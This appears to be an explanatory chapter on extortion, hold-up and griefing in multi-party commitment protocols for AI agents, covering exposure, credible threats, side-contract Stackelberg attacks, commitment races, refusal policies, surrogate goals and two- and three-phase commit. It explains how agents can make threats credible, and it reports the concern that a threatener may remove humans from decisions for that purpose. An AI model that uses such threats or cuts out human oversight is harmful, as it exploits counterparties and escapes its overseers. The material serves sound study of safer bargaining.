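# Hold-out and blackmail in multi-party commitment protocols for AI agents

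## What a commitment protocol is and where it can be exploited

A commitment protocol is a fixed sequence of steps by which several parties become bound to a joint deal. Databases use such protocols to update several copies of a record together, companies use them to sign contracts, and traders use them to swap assets across blockchains. The parties rarely become bound at the same instant, so there is usually a period when one party can no longer withdraw its money or promise but another can still leave. The party that can leave may use that freedom to demand better terms, stall, or wreck the deal. Software agents that sign and pay on their owners' behalf face the same problem.

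### One deal, step by step

Suppose agent A buys for a design studio and agent B sells time on a cluster of processors. The studio needs one night of processing, which it values at 110 coins. B charges 100 coins and spends 95 to provide the night. If the deal goes through, A gains 10 and B gains 5. The agents agree that A will lock up 100 coins, B will then run the job and deliver the result, and B will collect the coins on delivery.

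A commitment is an act that removes some of a party's later choices. Locking the coins is a commitment because A can no longer spend them on another supplier tonight. The coins are now in escrow, where a third party or a program holds assets until stated conditions release or refund them. Here the holder is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. Its code is public, so a party that calls the contract knows what it will execute, as Engel, Herlihy and Xue note in *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021). If B has delivered nothing by the deadline, called the timeout, of noon the next day, the contract sends the coins back to A.

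The contract controls the coins but cannot make B follow the protocol. Engel and colleagues describe a protocol as an agreement that the parties can monitor but not enforce. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) likewise defines the moves a party can make separately from the moves the protocol allows. B can leave after A has locked its coins, even though this breaks the agreement.

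A common test of fair exchange, which that paper takes from the computer scientist N. Asokan, is that at the end either both parties have what they wanted or neither has gained anything valuable. The deal between A and B passes this test even if B leaves, because A gets its 100 coins back. But A is still worse off than if it had never started, because it has paid fees, its money has sat idle, and it has lost the night. In this example, the total loss is 3 coins.

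### Hold-up, hold-out, griefing and extortion

Writers on these problems use four terms that are easy to confuse. The terms differ in who is already bound and what the free party can do.

| | Who is already bound | What the free party does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-up | A party that has made an investment it cannot recover | Reopens the terms |
| Hold-out | Possibly nobody, but the deal needs one more consent | Withholds that consent to get a larger share |
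| Griefing | A party whose assets stay locked until the timeout | Leaves midway |
| Extortion (blackmail) | A party that can no longer leave without loss | Demands a payment or concession under threat of harm |

All four can occur in the processing deal. Hold-up becomes possible if one rule changes so that the coins move only when A confirms delivery. Once B has run the job, it can't recover the 95 coins it spent. A can then offer 60 for work that the two had priced at 100, and B does better accepting 60 than getting nothing.

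Hold-out requires a third party. Suppose the job needs a software licence that agent C controls. The deal would gain A and B 15 coins in total, so C can demand nearly all of that before anyone has locked anything. If A has already locked its coins, C can demand up to 18, because A and B would also pay to avoid A's loss of 3. C has this leverage because the job needs its licence, and the other parties' commitments only increase it.

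Griefing is the simplest of the four, since B only has to leave. *4-Swap* (2025), a paper on exchanges between blockchains, describes the standard case, in which one party locks its tokens, the other exits, and the first must wait for the deadline to get a refund. The victim's coins stay locked whether or not B is malicious. Engel and colleagues, for example, describe a trader who walks away because the market has moved since the other side put its coins in escrow.

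If B first says that it will leave unless A pays more, leaving becomes the threat in an attempt at extortion. Extortion is harder to distinguish from hold-up. A party that reopens the terms may make no threat, and may instead plead poverty or claim that its costs have risen. But in both cases, the other side has to work out how much it stands to lose and whether the free party would really leave.

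### Exposure

A party's exposure is how much worse off it would be if the others abandoned the deal now than if they completed it. Once A has locked its coins, completion leaves it 10 coins up and abandonment leaves it 3 coins down:

exposure = 10 − (−3) = 13.

A would therefore pay at most 13 coins to save the deal. That is much less than the 100 coins in escrow, because the contract will return those, but more than the deal was ever worth to A. If B extracts 12 coins, A finishes 2 below where it began. Paying was still the better choice at that moment, since refusing would have left A 3 below.

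Exposure depends heavily on a party's outside option, meaning the best it can get if this deal fails. Suppose another seller was offering the same night of processing for 101 coins before A locked any money. A would have gained 9 coins from that deal, so B's departure would have cost A only 1 coin. Then A locks its money with B, and the other seller's offer lapses during the night. A's exposure rises from 1 coin to 13, even though no price has changed.

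The exposure also depends on how long the coins are locked. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (2022) puts the cost of a griefing attack on the order of the number of coins locked multiplied by the time they stay locked. (An HTLC, or hashed timelock contract, is the escrow device behind most swaps between blockchains.) If A's loss of 3 came entirely from idle money, halving the timeout would cut that loss to 1.5 and the exposure to 11.5. The other 10 coins are the gain from the deal itself, which a shorter timeout would not reduce.

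Economists had a closely related measure long before blockchains. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) describes a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase takes another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the same service. The press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day if it were moved elsewhere.

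Klein and colleagues call the press's earnings above that salvage value its quasi-rent, which here is 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day. The first publisher cannot seize all of it, because the printer will turn to the second publisher if the offer falls below $3,500. The printer's exposure, meaning the part at risk, is therefore 5,500 − 3,500 = $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. Before the printer bought the press, its exposure was zero, because the deal would only have broken even and the printer would have lost nothing without it. Even if the market for presses was perfectly competitive on the day of purchase, that competition does not help the printer afterwards.

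### When a threat to walk away is credible

Exposure limits how much B can extract, but B may not be able to extract anything. Suppose that after the coins are locked, B writes to A and threatens to leave unless A pays 8 more. A should ask what B would do if A refused.

The answer comes from backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, with each player choosing what is best for it at that point. The last move is B's, after A refuses the demand. B gains 5 if it delivers at the old price and nothing if it leaves, so it delivers. A can foresee this, so it refuses. B can foresee the refusal, so the demand is not worth sending. A loses none of the 13 coins it had at stake.

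Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach this result in a general model. Their threatener cannot bind itself to carry out the threat if the victim refuses, or to hold back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener something, the threat cannot extract money, however badly the victim would suffer. This exposes a weakness in the older printing-press analysis. Klein and colleagues also consider a printer who threatens to pull out its press, which they call credible because even a short stoppage would cost a newspaper dearly. That cost explains why the newspaper might pay, but whether the printer would carry out the threat depends on what the printer loses by leaving, which the example leaves out.

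B can escape the argument in three ways, and the first is to bind itself. Suppose B places 6 coins of its own in a second smart contract, which destroys them if B delivers at the old price. Delivering at 100 would now leave B with 5 − 6 = −1, while walking away costs it nothing, so B would walk away. A can see this by reading the second contract. Any forfeit above 5 coins makes the threat credible, and B can use it to press for up to 13. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, describes existing cryptographic commitment devices that coordinate trading programs with millions to billions of dollars at stake, and warns that users and mediators can exploit such devices. A could also have moved first by binding itself to refuse every new demand. When both sides can make conditional commitments, which are binding rules of the form "if you do this, I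 will do that", the outcome depends largely on who moves first.

B may also have a better offer. If another buyer will pay 103 for the same night, B gains 8 by leaving and 5 by staying, so its threat to leave is credible without a commitment device. A must then add at least 3 coins to keep B, and would add up to 13. Shavell and Spier find that when carrying out the threat would benefit the threatener and the game has a last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener goes ahead, because money handed over in advance would not change what the threatener prefers to do next. In a game without a last round, regular payments can deter the threatener, because it would lose the later ones by carrying out the threat. A can more simply put the extra money into the escrow. With a price of 104 due on delivery, B gains 9 by finishing the job and 8 by leaving.

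Or B can make A believe one of these things. A cannot see B's costs or its other customers. Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will leave if A refuses. Refusal is then worth 10(1 − p) − 3p = 10 − 13p to A. Paying an extra amount X that secures delivery is worth 10 − X. So A should pay whenever

X ≤ 13p,

that is, whenever the demand is no larger than A's exposure multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. A demand for 4 coins succeeds if A thinks that chance is 31% or more.

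The demand on its own should barely change A's estimate, because B could send the same message just as easily if it had no other buyer. An action that makes B lose something would be better evidence. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion works, mentions carrying out part of the threat, which for B could mean letting the first hours of the night go unused. The essay also describes a defence in which a possible target publicly announces that it never gives in, so that any later concession would damage its credibility. This works best for a party that other sellers will meet again and whose record they can check. An agent newly set up for a single purchase has no such record to protect.

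The same question applies to every protocol in the rest of this subject: at each step, who is bound, who is free, and what can the free party extract? The free party can extract at most the bound party's exposure, and how much of that it can actually get depends on its own payoff from leaving.

### Why the question matters for AI agents

A human buyer who received B's demand would probably stop to think or phone another supplier, but many AI agents now pay without a person approving each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts digital dollars in an agent's wallet and the agent buys data, computing power or software checks as it works. On one blockchain, the running total of payments through x402, a protocol for such automatic payments, rose from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million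 a little over a year later.

That count overstates what agents do. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interested party can manufacture such settlements, and *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) finds that most x402 volume does not come from agents. More than 87% of the payments were also for less than ten cents. A buyer that pays a few cents and gets its data at once risks very little.

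On larger jobs, by contrast, an agent's exposure can grow as it spends. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to build and run an advertising campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script, and pays a social network to show the result. Each purchase is worth little without the ones that follow. Developers are also drafting escrow standards for paid work between agents. In one draft, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the client locks the whole budget before the provider submits anything, which puts the client in exactly A's position.

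The usual safeguard is a spending limit. The payment service in AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) enforces limits that the operator sets in advance. Under AP2, an open protocol for purchases by agents, a user can sign a mandate with an expiry time and then leave the agent to buy alone; one sample instruction is to get two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. (The protocol's roadmap left support for such purchases to a version after the first.)

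A limit can work as a commitment to refuse. If the studio caps A at 100 coins and B knows it, B gains nothing by asking for 108. A cap of 115 gives no protection, because it leaves room for the full 13. The mandate may even help the seller. Under AP2, the merchant needs it to fill the order, and it can contain the agent's plain-language restatement of the user's request. If that restatement includes the maximum price and reaches the seller before the price is final, the seller knows how much more it can ask for. Whatever the cap, A still loses 3 coins if B leaves.

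## Who gains from committing first

In the processing deal, agent A weakened its position by locking its coins, which left it exposed. Agent B then strengthened its own position by deploying a contract that penalised B for delivering at the old price, which made its threat to leave credible.

Locking the coins raises A's loss if the deal fails but leaves A free to pay more when B asks. B's contract commits B to deliver at 108 and leave at 100, so A has to choose knowing how B will respond to each.

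*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between committing to a move and committing to a rule. A player who must commit to rock before the other chooses can expect to lose, but one who first commits to the rule "whatever you play, I will play what beats it" is certain to win.

A could have used such a rule too, before it locked anything. Any price between B's cost of 95 and A's value of 110 leaves both better off. Suppose A deposits 15 coins in a contract that destroys them if A pays more than 96. Paying 100 would leave A with 10 − 15 = −5, so B can believe that A will refuse that price. B gains 1 coin if it sells at 96 and nothing if it doesn't sell, so it sells. If B acts first, with a contract that destroys 15 of its coins if it sells below 109, then A gains 1 coin and B gains 14. The party that commits while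 the other can still respond gets nearly all the gain.

A rule such as a known spending cap of 100 coins can also protect a deposit. B can still hurt A by leaving, but it can no longer use that threat to get money from A.

### The best conditional rule for two parties

Harrenstein and colleagues study the advantage of committing first in a small game. Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second.

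| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, Column plays left, because left gives it a higher payoff whatever Row does. Row anticipates this and plays top, so each gets 2. A simple promise does not help Column, because Row still plays top if Column commits to left, and if Column commits to right, Row plays bottom and Column gets 1.

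A conditional rule does help. Column binds itself to play right if Row plays top, and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom and Column gets 3. Carrying out the threat to play right would cost Column 2 coins, since it would get 0 instead of 2. Backward induction would therefore rule out the threat if Column were free to reconsider, but the commitment removes that freedom. Because Row plays bottom, Column never has to carry out the threat.

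Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best rule in any two-party game:

1. The party that commits first picks the outcome it likes best and promises to play its part in it.
2. For every other action the second party might take, it threatens the reply that leaves the second party worst off.
3. If none of those other actions would now pay the second party more than the promised outcome, the rule works.
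4. If one of them would, the first party moves on to its next-best outcome and tries again.

Column's rule passes on the first attempt. Suppose Row commits first instead. Row's favourite outcome is the one where Row plays bottom and Column plays right, which gives Row 3 and Column 1. But Column can get at least 2 by playing left, whatever Row threatens, so this attempt fails. Row settles for top and left, which gives it 2. Each party therefore does better by committing first: Column gets 3 instead of 2, and Row gets 2 instead of 1.

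When there are more parties, each chooses the best rule it can, given the rules earlier parties have fixed and the effect on later parties. Harrenstein and colleagues call the resulting set of rules an "extortion", even when nobody demands anything. Their model assumes that the rules bind absolutely and cover every case, and that circumstances decide the order in which parties commit.

The same procedure can also produce cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma, two parties get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other party gets 0. The party that commits first would prefer to get 5, but the other party won't accept 0 when it can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. The first party's next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, which it secures by committing to the rule "I cooperate if you do, and defect if you don't".

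Harrenstein and colleagues prove that an efficient result of this kind is always available, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If a set of rules leads to an outcome that could be improved for someone without hurting anyone else, the parties can keep every threat and promise the better outcome instead. Since nobody gets less from the new promise, threats that were strong enough before are still strong enough. But efficiency doesn't prevent one party from forcing a poor deal on another, since the outcome that pays Row 1 and Column 3 is also efficient.

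### Why a third party changes the answer

With two parties, committing first to a conditional rule is never worse than committing second. Suppose B commits first and the game ends in some outcome. If A had gone first instead, it could have promised to play its part in that outcome and threatened to punish B for doing anything else. This would fail only if B had some action that left it better off than that outcome whatever A did. But B would then have committed to that action when it moved first. Since it did not, no such action exists, and A can do at least as well by going first.

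This reasoning fails when a third party can commit in between. Harrenstein and colleagues give an example in which a player called Matrix joins Row and Column and chooses which of two payoff tables applies.

| Row | Column | Matrix | Payoffs to Row, Column, Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | left | table 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| top | left | table 2 | 2, 1, 2 |
| bottom | right | either | 1, 2, 1 |
| any other combination | | either | 0, 0, 0 |

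Row and Matrix always get the same payoff, and both want top, left and table 2. Column wants bottom and right. Suppose Row commits first, then Column, then Matrix. Row binds itself to play top whatever happens. Column can get 1 from left or 0 from right, so it plays left. Matrix chooses table 2 and gets 2.

Suppose instead that Matrix commits first, then Column, then Row. The choice of table affects the payoffs only when Row plays top and Column plays left, so Matrix has nothing to threaten Column with if Column plays right. Column commits to right. Row then plays bottom, which gives it 1, because top would give it 0. Column gets 2 and Matrix gets 1, half of what it got by committing last.

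Matrix loses because Row, the ally with a usable threat, now commits after Column. If Row had committed second, Matrix would have kept its payoff of 2. An agent that rushes to commit can therefore undermine a threat that would have helped it.

This is consistent with the claim in *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a party can always deploy an empty one. The comparison there is between committing first and having no commitment at all, and Matrix would also get 1 without a contract, as long as Column still committed before Row.

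### Rules about other parties' rules

A rule can respond to others' commitments as well as to their actions, which are all the rules so far have responded to. Responding to commitments is more powerful when there are at least three parties. In another game from Harrenstein and colleagues, Matrix again commits first, Column second and Row last.

| Row | Column | Matrix | Payoffs to Row, Column, Matrix |
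|---|---|---|---|
| top | left | table 1 | 1, 4, 0 |
| top | right | table 1 | 1, 4, 0 |
| top | left | table 2 | 4, 1, 1 |
| top | right | table 2 | 4, 0, 0 |
| bottom | left | either | 3, 3, 2 |
| bottom | right | either | 0, 0, 2 |

Matrix gets 2 only if Row plays bottom, and no rule about actions can make Row do that. If Matrix answers top with table 2 whatever Column does, Row plays top and gets 4. If Matrix answers top with table 1 for even one of Column's choices, Column can make that choice and get 4. To keep Row at top, Column commits to playing right if Row plays bottom, which would leave Row with 0. Row then plays top for 1, and Matrix gets nothing.

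Matrix can instead make its rule depend on whether Column makes the threat. It binds itself to choose table 2 if Row plays top and Column has made that threat, and table 1 otherwise. If Column makes the threat, Row plays top and Column gets at most 1. If Column drops the threat and binds itself to left, Row plays bottom because it gets 3 there and only 1 from top, and Column gets 3. So Column drops the threat, and Matrix gets 2.

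A counter-threat like this has to come early. In the full version of *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) analyze a game with three parties, here called the leader, the target and the bystander. The leader chooses which of the other two moves next. The bystander can pick outcome 1 or 2, and the target can pick outcome 3 or 4.

| | Ranking of outcomes, best to worst |
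|---|---|
| Leader | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
| Target | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Bystander | 3, 2, 1, 4 |

If nobody can commit, the leader chooses the target's branch and the target picks outcome 3, which suits the target and the bystander best. If the leader can commit before the target, it announces that it will choose the bystander's branch unless the target binds itself to outcome 4. The bystander would then pick outcome 2, which is the worst outcome for the target, so the target binds itself to outcome 4.

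The bystander wants to help the target, since outcome 4 is the bystander's worst. If the bystander commits before the leader, it can bind itself to pick outcome 1 if the leader makes the threat. The target would then rather take outcome 1 than give in. The threat would leave the leader with 1 instead of 3, so the leader doesn't make it. If the bystander commits last, it cannot help, because it would pick outcome 2 over outcome 1 if the leader came to its branch, and the target knows this when deciding whether to give in.

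### Smart contracts as commitment devices

People can rarely bind themselves absolutely, and when they do, others may doubt it. Smart contracts remove much of that difficulty, because their code is public and their owners cannot change it after deployment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a contract as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of every sequence of moves the parties could make. The contract matters to the other parties only through which of its owner's moves it rules out. Choosing a contract becomes an extra move at the start, and backward induction then solves the enlarged game.

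With one contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits first and a rival that responds. With two contracts, it is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces in advance how it will respond to every strategy the follower might choose, rather than committing to one course of action.

The conference version of *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains the reverse kind of commitment with Britain's letters of last resort, the sealed orders that a new prime minister writes to submarine commanders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter that orders retaliation is an ordinary commitment, which deters the enemy if the enemy believes it. But if the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines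 to strike if the letter calls for retaliation, the prime minister must choose between provoking an attack and leaving the country undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

Landis and Schwartzbach point out that one program can enforce a rule about another even though no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The leader can demand that the follower deploy one exact piece of code, and the leader's contract then only has to check whether the follower has deployed it.

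A protocol that is secure in analysis may therefore be insecure in use, because designers usually analyse only the moves that their own contract offers, while the parties can deploy further contracts to act for them. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls these side contracts and compares them to ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files and restores them only for a payment. When a party uses this kind of commitment to shift the outcome of a game in its favour, it is called a Stackelberg attack.

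In an auction, a bidder who commits first can gain by threatening only to bid as it normally would. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers three bidders competing for two identical items, where each winner pays its own bid. Suppose the items are worth 60, 80 and 100 to them. Normally the two higher bidders each offer just over 60, gain about 20 and 40, and leave the seller with about 120. Now suppose the highest bidder deploys a contract that commits it to bid slightly more than the others if they bind themselves to bid almost nothing, and just over 60 if they don't. If they comply, it gets an item nearly free, and the other two enter a lottery for the second item, worth about 30 and 40 to them on average. Both prefer this to the normal auction, where they gain 0 and about 20. The seller gets close to nothing.

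The leader threatens only to bid normally, so carrying out the threat would cost it nothing extra. The attack requires the bidders to have similar valuations. With three bidders, if the one with the highest valuation leads, the lowest valuation must be more than about half the middle one, or the middle bidder will prefer the normal auction. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack also works in theory against the mechanism that sets transaction fees on Ethereum, a large blockchain.

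Sellers can use the same technique against buyers. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), the first vendor in a popsicle-selling game charges the buyer the popsicle's full value by making its strategy depend on the other parties' commitments. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes how investors who supply a trading program with coins can use a contract called the Grim Forker against the people who set the program's fees. These attacks are theoretical, and the auction example also assumes that bidders know one another's valuations, which is at best roughly true of real markets.

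Checking a protocol for such weaknesses is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time. For a game with two contracts in which everyone sees every move, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the game tree multiplied by the number of possible endings. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game unaffected by commitments from a given number of parties is also unaffected when fewer can commit. A designer who has shown that a game is unaffected with the most parties committing therefore need not check smaller numbers. Landis and Schwartzbach also tested two small published escrow designs and found that one was open to attack.

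### The race to commit

If the first party to commit to a binding rule gets most of the gain, every party wants to commit before the others do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a trap for agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a threat whenever it expects a better outcome from giving in than from resisting, even if the threatener gained its position by bad behaviour. Others therefore have a reason to threaten the agent, and the agent has a reason to threaten them first. Kokotajlo warns that such agents may commit too soon, with disastrous results.

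An agent that commits early knows less about the other parties, and may not know that they have committed too. Harrenstein and colleagues also illustrate this with a small game. Row can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by convincing Column that it will play bottom. Column can secure its best payoff, 3, by convincing Row that it will play left. If both commit and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, Row plays bottom, Column plays left, and both get 0.

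Committing earlier helps B only if A reads B's contract while A is still free to respond. If A binds itself to a price without looking, B gains nothing from its earlier start. This suggests that A can defend itself by committing before it works out what B will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* once relied on this idea (ASI is artificial superintelligence), but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post now claims only that its proposal can keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Refusing to look also has a drawback, because B can do the same.

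Delegating to software makes it easier to compete to commit first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats. A threat may be credible only if no human can stop it, so a party that wants to be believed has a reason to remove people from the decision.

One remedy is to remove the order of commitment. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), each party submits a rule that maps the others' actions to its own, together with a deposit that caps what it can be made to invest. A coordinating contract collects the rules, searches for a set of actions that satisfies all of them, carries out the investments and returns the unused money. No party can see another's rule before choosing its own.

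The rules may conflict. If Row commits to matching Column's action and Column commits to doing the opposite of Row's, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. To avoid this, Gudmundsson and Hougaard focus on rules under which a party never invests less when the others invest more, because such rules always have at least one consistent outcome. For a project where each contribution benefits everyone but loses money for the contributor, they recommend that each party match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. If everyone adopts this rule, full investment is an equilibrium. A party that refuses to invest lowers the average until nobody invests, so it gains nothing by free-riding.

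Conditional rules work well when the parties want roughly the same thing, as in a shared investment. They help less in a dispute over price. When two parties want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, rules to match each other don't settle which outcome they choose, because the rules are consistent with both. The parties also have to be able to see each other's rules. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such schemes may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which is often impractical.

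### A policy of never paying

A party that expects threats can adopt a general policy of refusing them instead of relying on a cap for each deal. If a buyer has such a policy, the contract that makes B's threat credible would only make B lose the deal and its gain of 5 coins.

A does not even need to refuse every time. Let q be the probability that A refuses a demand for 8 extra coins. If A pays, B gains 5 + 8 = 13, and if A refuses, B must leave and gains nothing. Without a threat B gains 5, so the threat is worth making only if

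13(1 − q) > 5,

which means that q is below about 62%. Any firmer policy deters B, provided that B knows about it.

A will still receive some threats, because B may not have heard of A's policy or may have deployed its contract before A announced it. B may also have a better offer and so gain by leaving. If A refuses and B leaves, A loses 3 coins, whereas it would have gained 2 by paying the 8.

Suppose that sellers threaten a share s of the buyers who pay, and a smaller share t of the buyers known to refuse, and that they carry out every threat a buyer refuses. A buyer who pays gains 10 − 8s on average, and one who refuses gains 10 − 13t. Refusing is better when

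t/s < 8/13,

so the policy has to scare off more than about 38% of threats. In general, t/s must be smaller than the demand divided by the exposure. If B asks for only 1 coin, the policy has to deter more than 92% of threats to be worth having. Modest demands are therefore the hardest to resist by policy, and a careful extortionist would keep its demands small.

A threatener may also carry out a threat to intimidate others. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a mafia that extorts a different business every day and kills owners who offer too little. Killing an owner gains the mafia nothing that day, but it frightens later victims into paying. If one owner forgets the mafia's record and offers little, the mafia still kills him because the other owners are watching. If all the owners verifiably forget together, and the mafia sees this, killing no longer builds a reputation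 and the mafia accepts low offers. Schlegel and Sun suggest that AI agents could make such forgetting credible by running on secure hardware that deletes what they have learned. The example also shows that if only one party has a policy of refusing, the threatener may punish that party as a warning to the rest.

Giving an agent an extra goal can reduce the damage from threats without changing how often it gives in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal that makes it mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses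 and she goes ahead. However, Alice has to believe that the agent has this goal, and she has no positive reason to switch to the harmless threat unless the agent gives in slightly less often to the harmful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on 101 scenarios, using language models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, even strong ones, often yielded to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before testing. The best method overall had the model detect a threat against the extra goal, translate it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and then respond to the translation in a fresh context. Simply telling the model to adopt the goal worked much less well.

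Refusal policies cause a different problem when both parties have one, because each has to decide what counts as a threat. Suppose A thinks the fair price for the night of processing is 102.5 coins, which splits the gain of 15 equally, and binds itself to refuse anything higher as extortion. B thinks the fair price is 104, because other buyers have paid that, and binds itself to refuse anything lower. Neither is trying to exploit the other, and both would gain at either price, but they lose the whole 15 coins because their fair prices differ by 1.5.

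A softer rule would save most such deals. A could accept a price of 104 with a probability just under 7.5/9, or about 83%. B gains 9 coins at that price, so on average it gets slightly less than the 7.5 it would have gained at A's fair price. B therefore has no reason to inflate its demand, but if it sincerely disagrees with A, the deal still goes through about 83% of the time. The drawback for A is that it sometimes accepts a price it considers unfair and sometimes loses a deal it would have liked.

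Even agents that can sign binding agreements may fail to settle such a dispute. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If only one player dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and rejects the coin toss.

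Their solution makes a clash less harmful without changing the underlying dispute. The players agree to play a substitute game with the same choices, in which each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, but the player who swerves gets 3 instead of 1, and a clash gives each player -2 instead of -9. Because the payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither ends up worse off than in the original game, whatever each expected the other to do. To produce those payoffs, the players in this example need a further option that raises their total payoff but that one of them would never choose alone, and a binding way to transfer money afterwards. They also have to sign the agreement before either has committed to daring.

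## Two-phase commit and contract signing: parties bound before the others

The parties in the games above race to bind themselves because an early rule shapes what everyone else does. In many practical protocols, however, a party gains nothing by committing early. Each party promises to go ahead if all the others do, then waits to hear whether they will. The classic example is two-phase commit, which databases use to update records on several machines together.

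### Two-phase commit, message by message

Suppose a bank moves 50 coins from an account on one machine to an account on another. If only one machine makes its change, money appears or vanishes, so both must make it or neither. Such an all-or-nothing set of changes is a transaction. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe how a process called the coordinator brings the machines, or sites, to a single decision:

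1. The coordinator sends each site a request to vote.
2. A site that can make its part of the change saves it to storage that survives a crash, keeps the affected records locked, and votes yes. A site that can't make the change votes no.
3. The coordinator commits the transaction if every vote is yes. It aborts if any vote is no or fails to arrive in time.
4. The coordinator sends out its decision. The sites apply or discard the change and release their locks.

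In Gray and Lamport's version of two-phase commit, one site starts the protocol by sending its yes vote. With N sites and a separate coordinator, the protocol takes 3N − 1 messages when nothing goes wrong.

A site can abort on its own until it votes. It gives up that right by voting yes, because the coordinator may already have told other sites to commit. It can't commit on its own either, because another site may have voted no. It can only wait, and meanwhile no other transaction can use the locked records.

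The wait is usually short, but *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) shows how it can last until somebody repairs a machine. Suppose there are three sites and site 1 is the coordinator. Site 3 votes yes, and then sites 1 and 2 both crash before site 3 hears the decision. One of them may have aborted the transaction, or every vote may have been yes and site 2 may have received the order to commit and carried it out just before it crashed. Site 3 has seen the same messages in both cases, so whether it commits or aborts, it may contradict what another site has already done.

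Extra survivors don't necessarily prevent blocking. *Mastering Agreement Problems in Distributed Systems* (Raynal and Singhal, 2001) gives an example with five participants. The coordinator sends its decision to two of them, and then all three crash. The remaining two have voted yes and can talk to each other, but neither knows the decision, so both stay blocked.

### Protocols that survive a crash

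Skeen worked out exactly when a protocol avoids this problem. For each state a site can be in, list the states that the other sites might be in at the same moment. The survivors of a crash can always finish the transaction if and only if the protocol meets two conditions:

- No state is compatible both with another site having committed and with another site having aborted.
- A site that doesn't yet know whether everyone voted yes can be sure that nobody has committed.

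Two-phase commit fails both conditions while a site that has voted yes is waiting for the outcome. Another site may have committed or aborted, and the waiting site doesn't know how the others voted.

Skeen's remedy, three-phase commit, adds a step between the vote and the commit. After collecting all the yes votes, the coordinator tells every site to get ready to commit. It gives the order to commit only when all of them have acknowledged this message.

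| State of a surviving site | What the others may have done in two-phase commit | What the others may have done in three-phase commit | What the survivor can safely do in three-phase commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted yes, heard nothing since | Committed or aborted | Aborted or got ready, but not committed | Abort |
| Ready to commit | (no such state) | Got ready or committed, but not aborted | Commit |

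If the coordinator crashes, the survivors choose a backup, which decides using the last column of the table. Before announcing the decision, the backup moves every other survivor into the same state as itself, so that if it also crashes, the next backup will reach the same decision.

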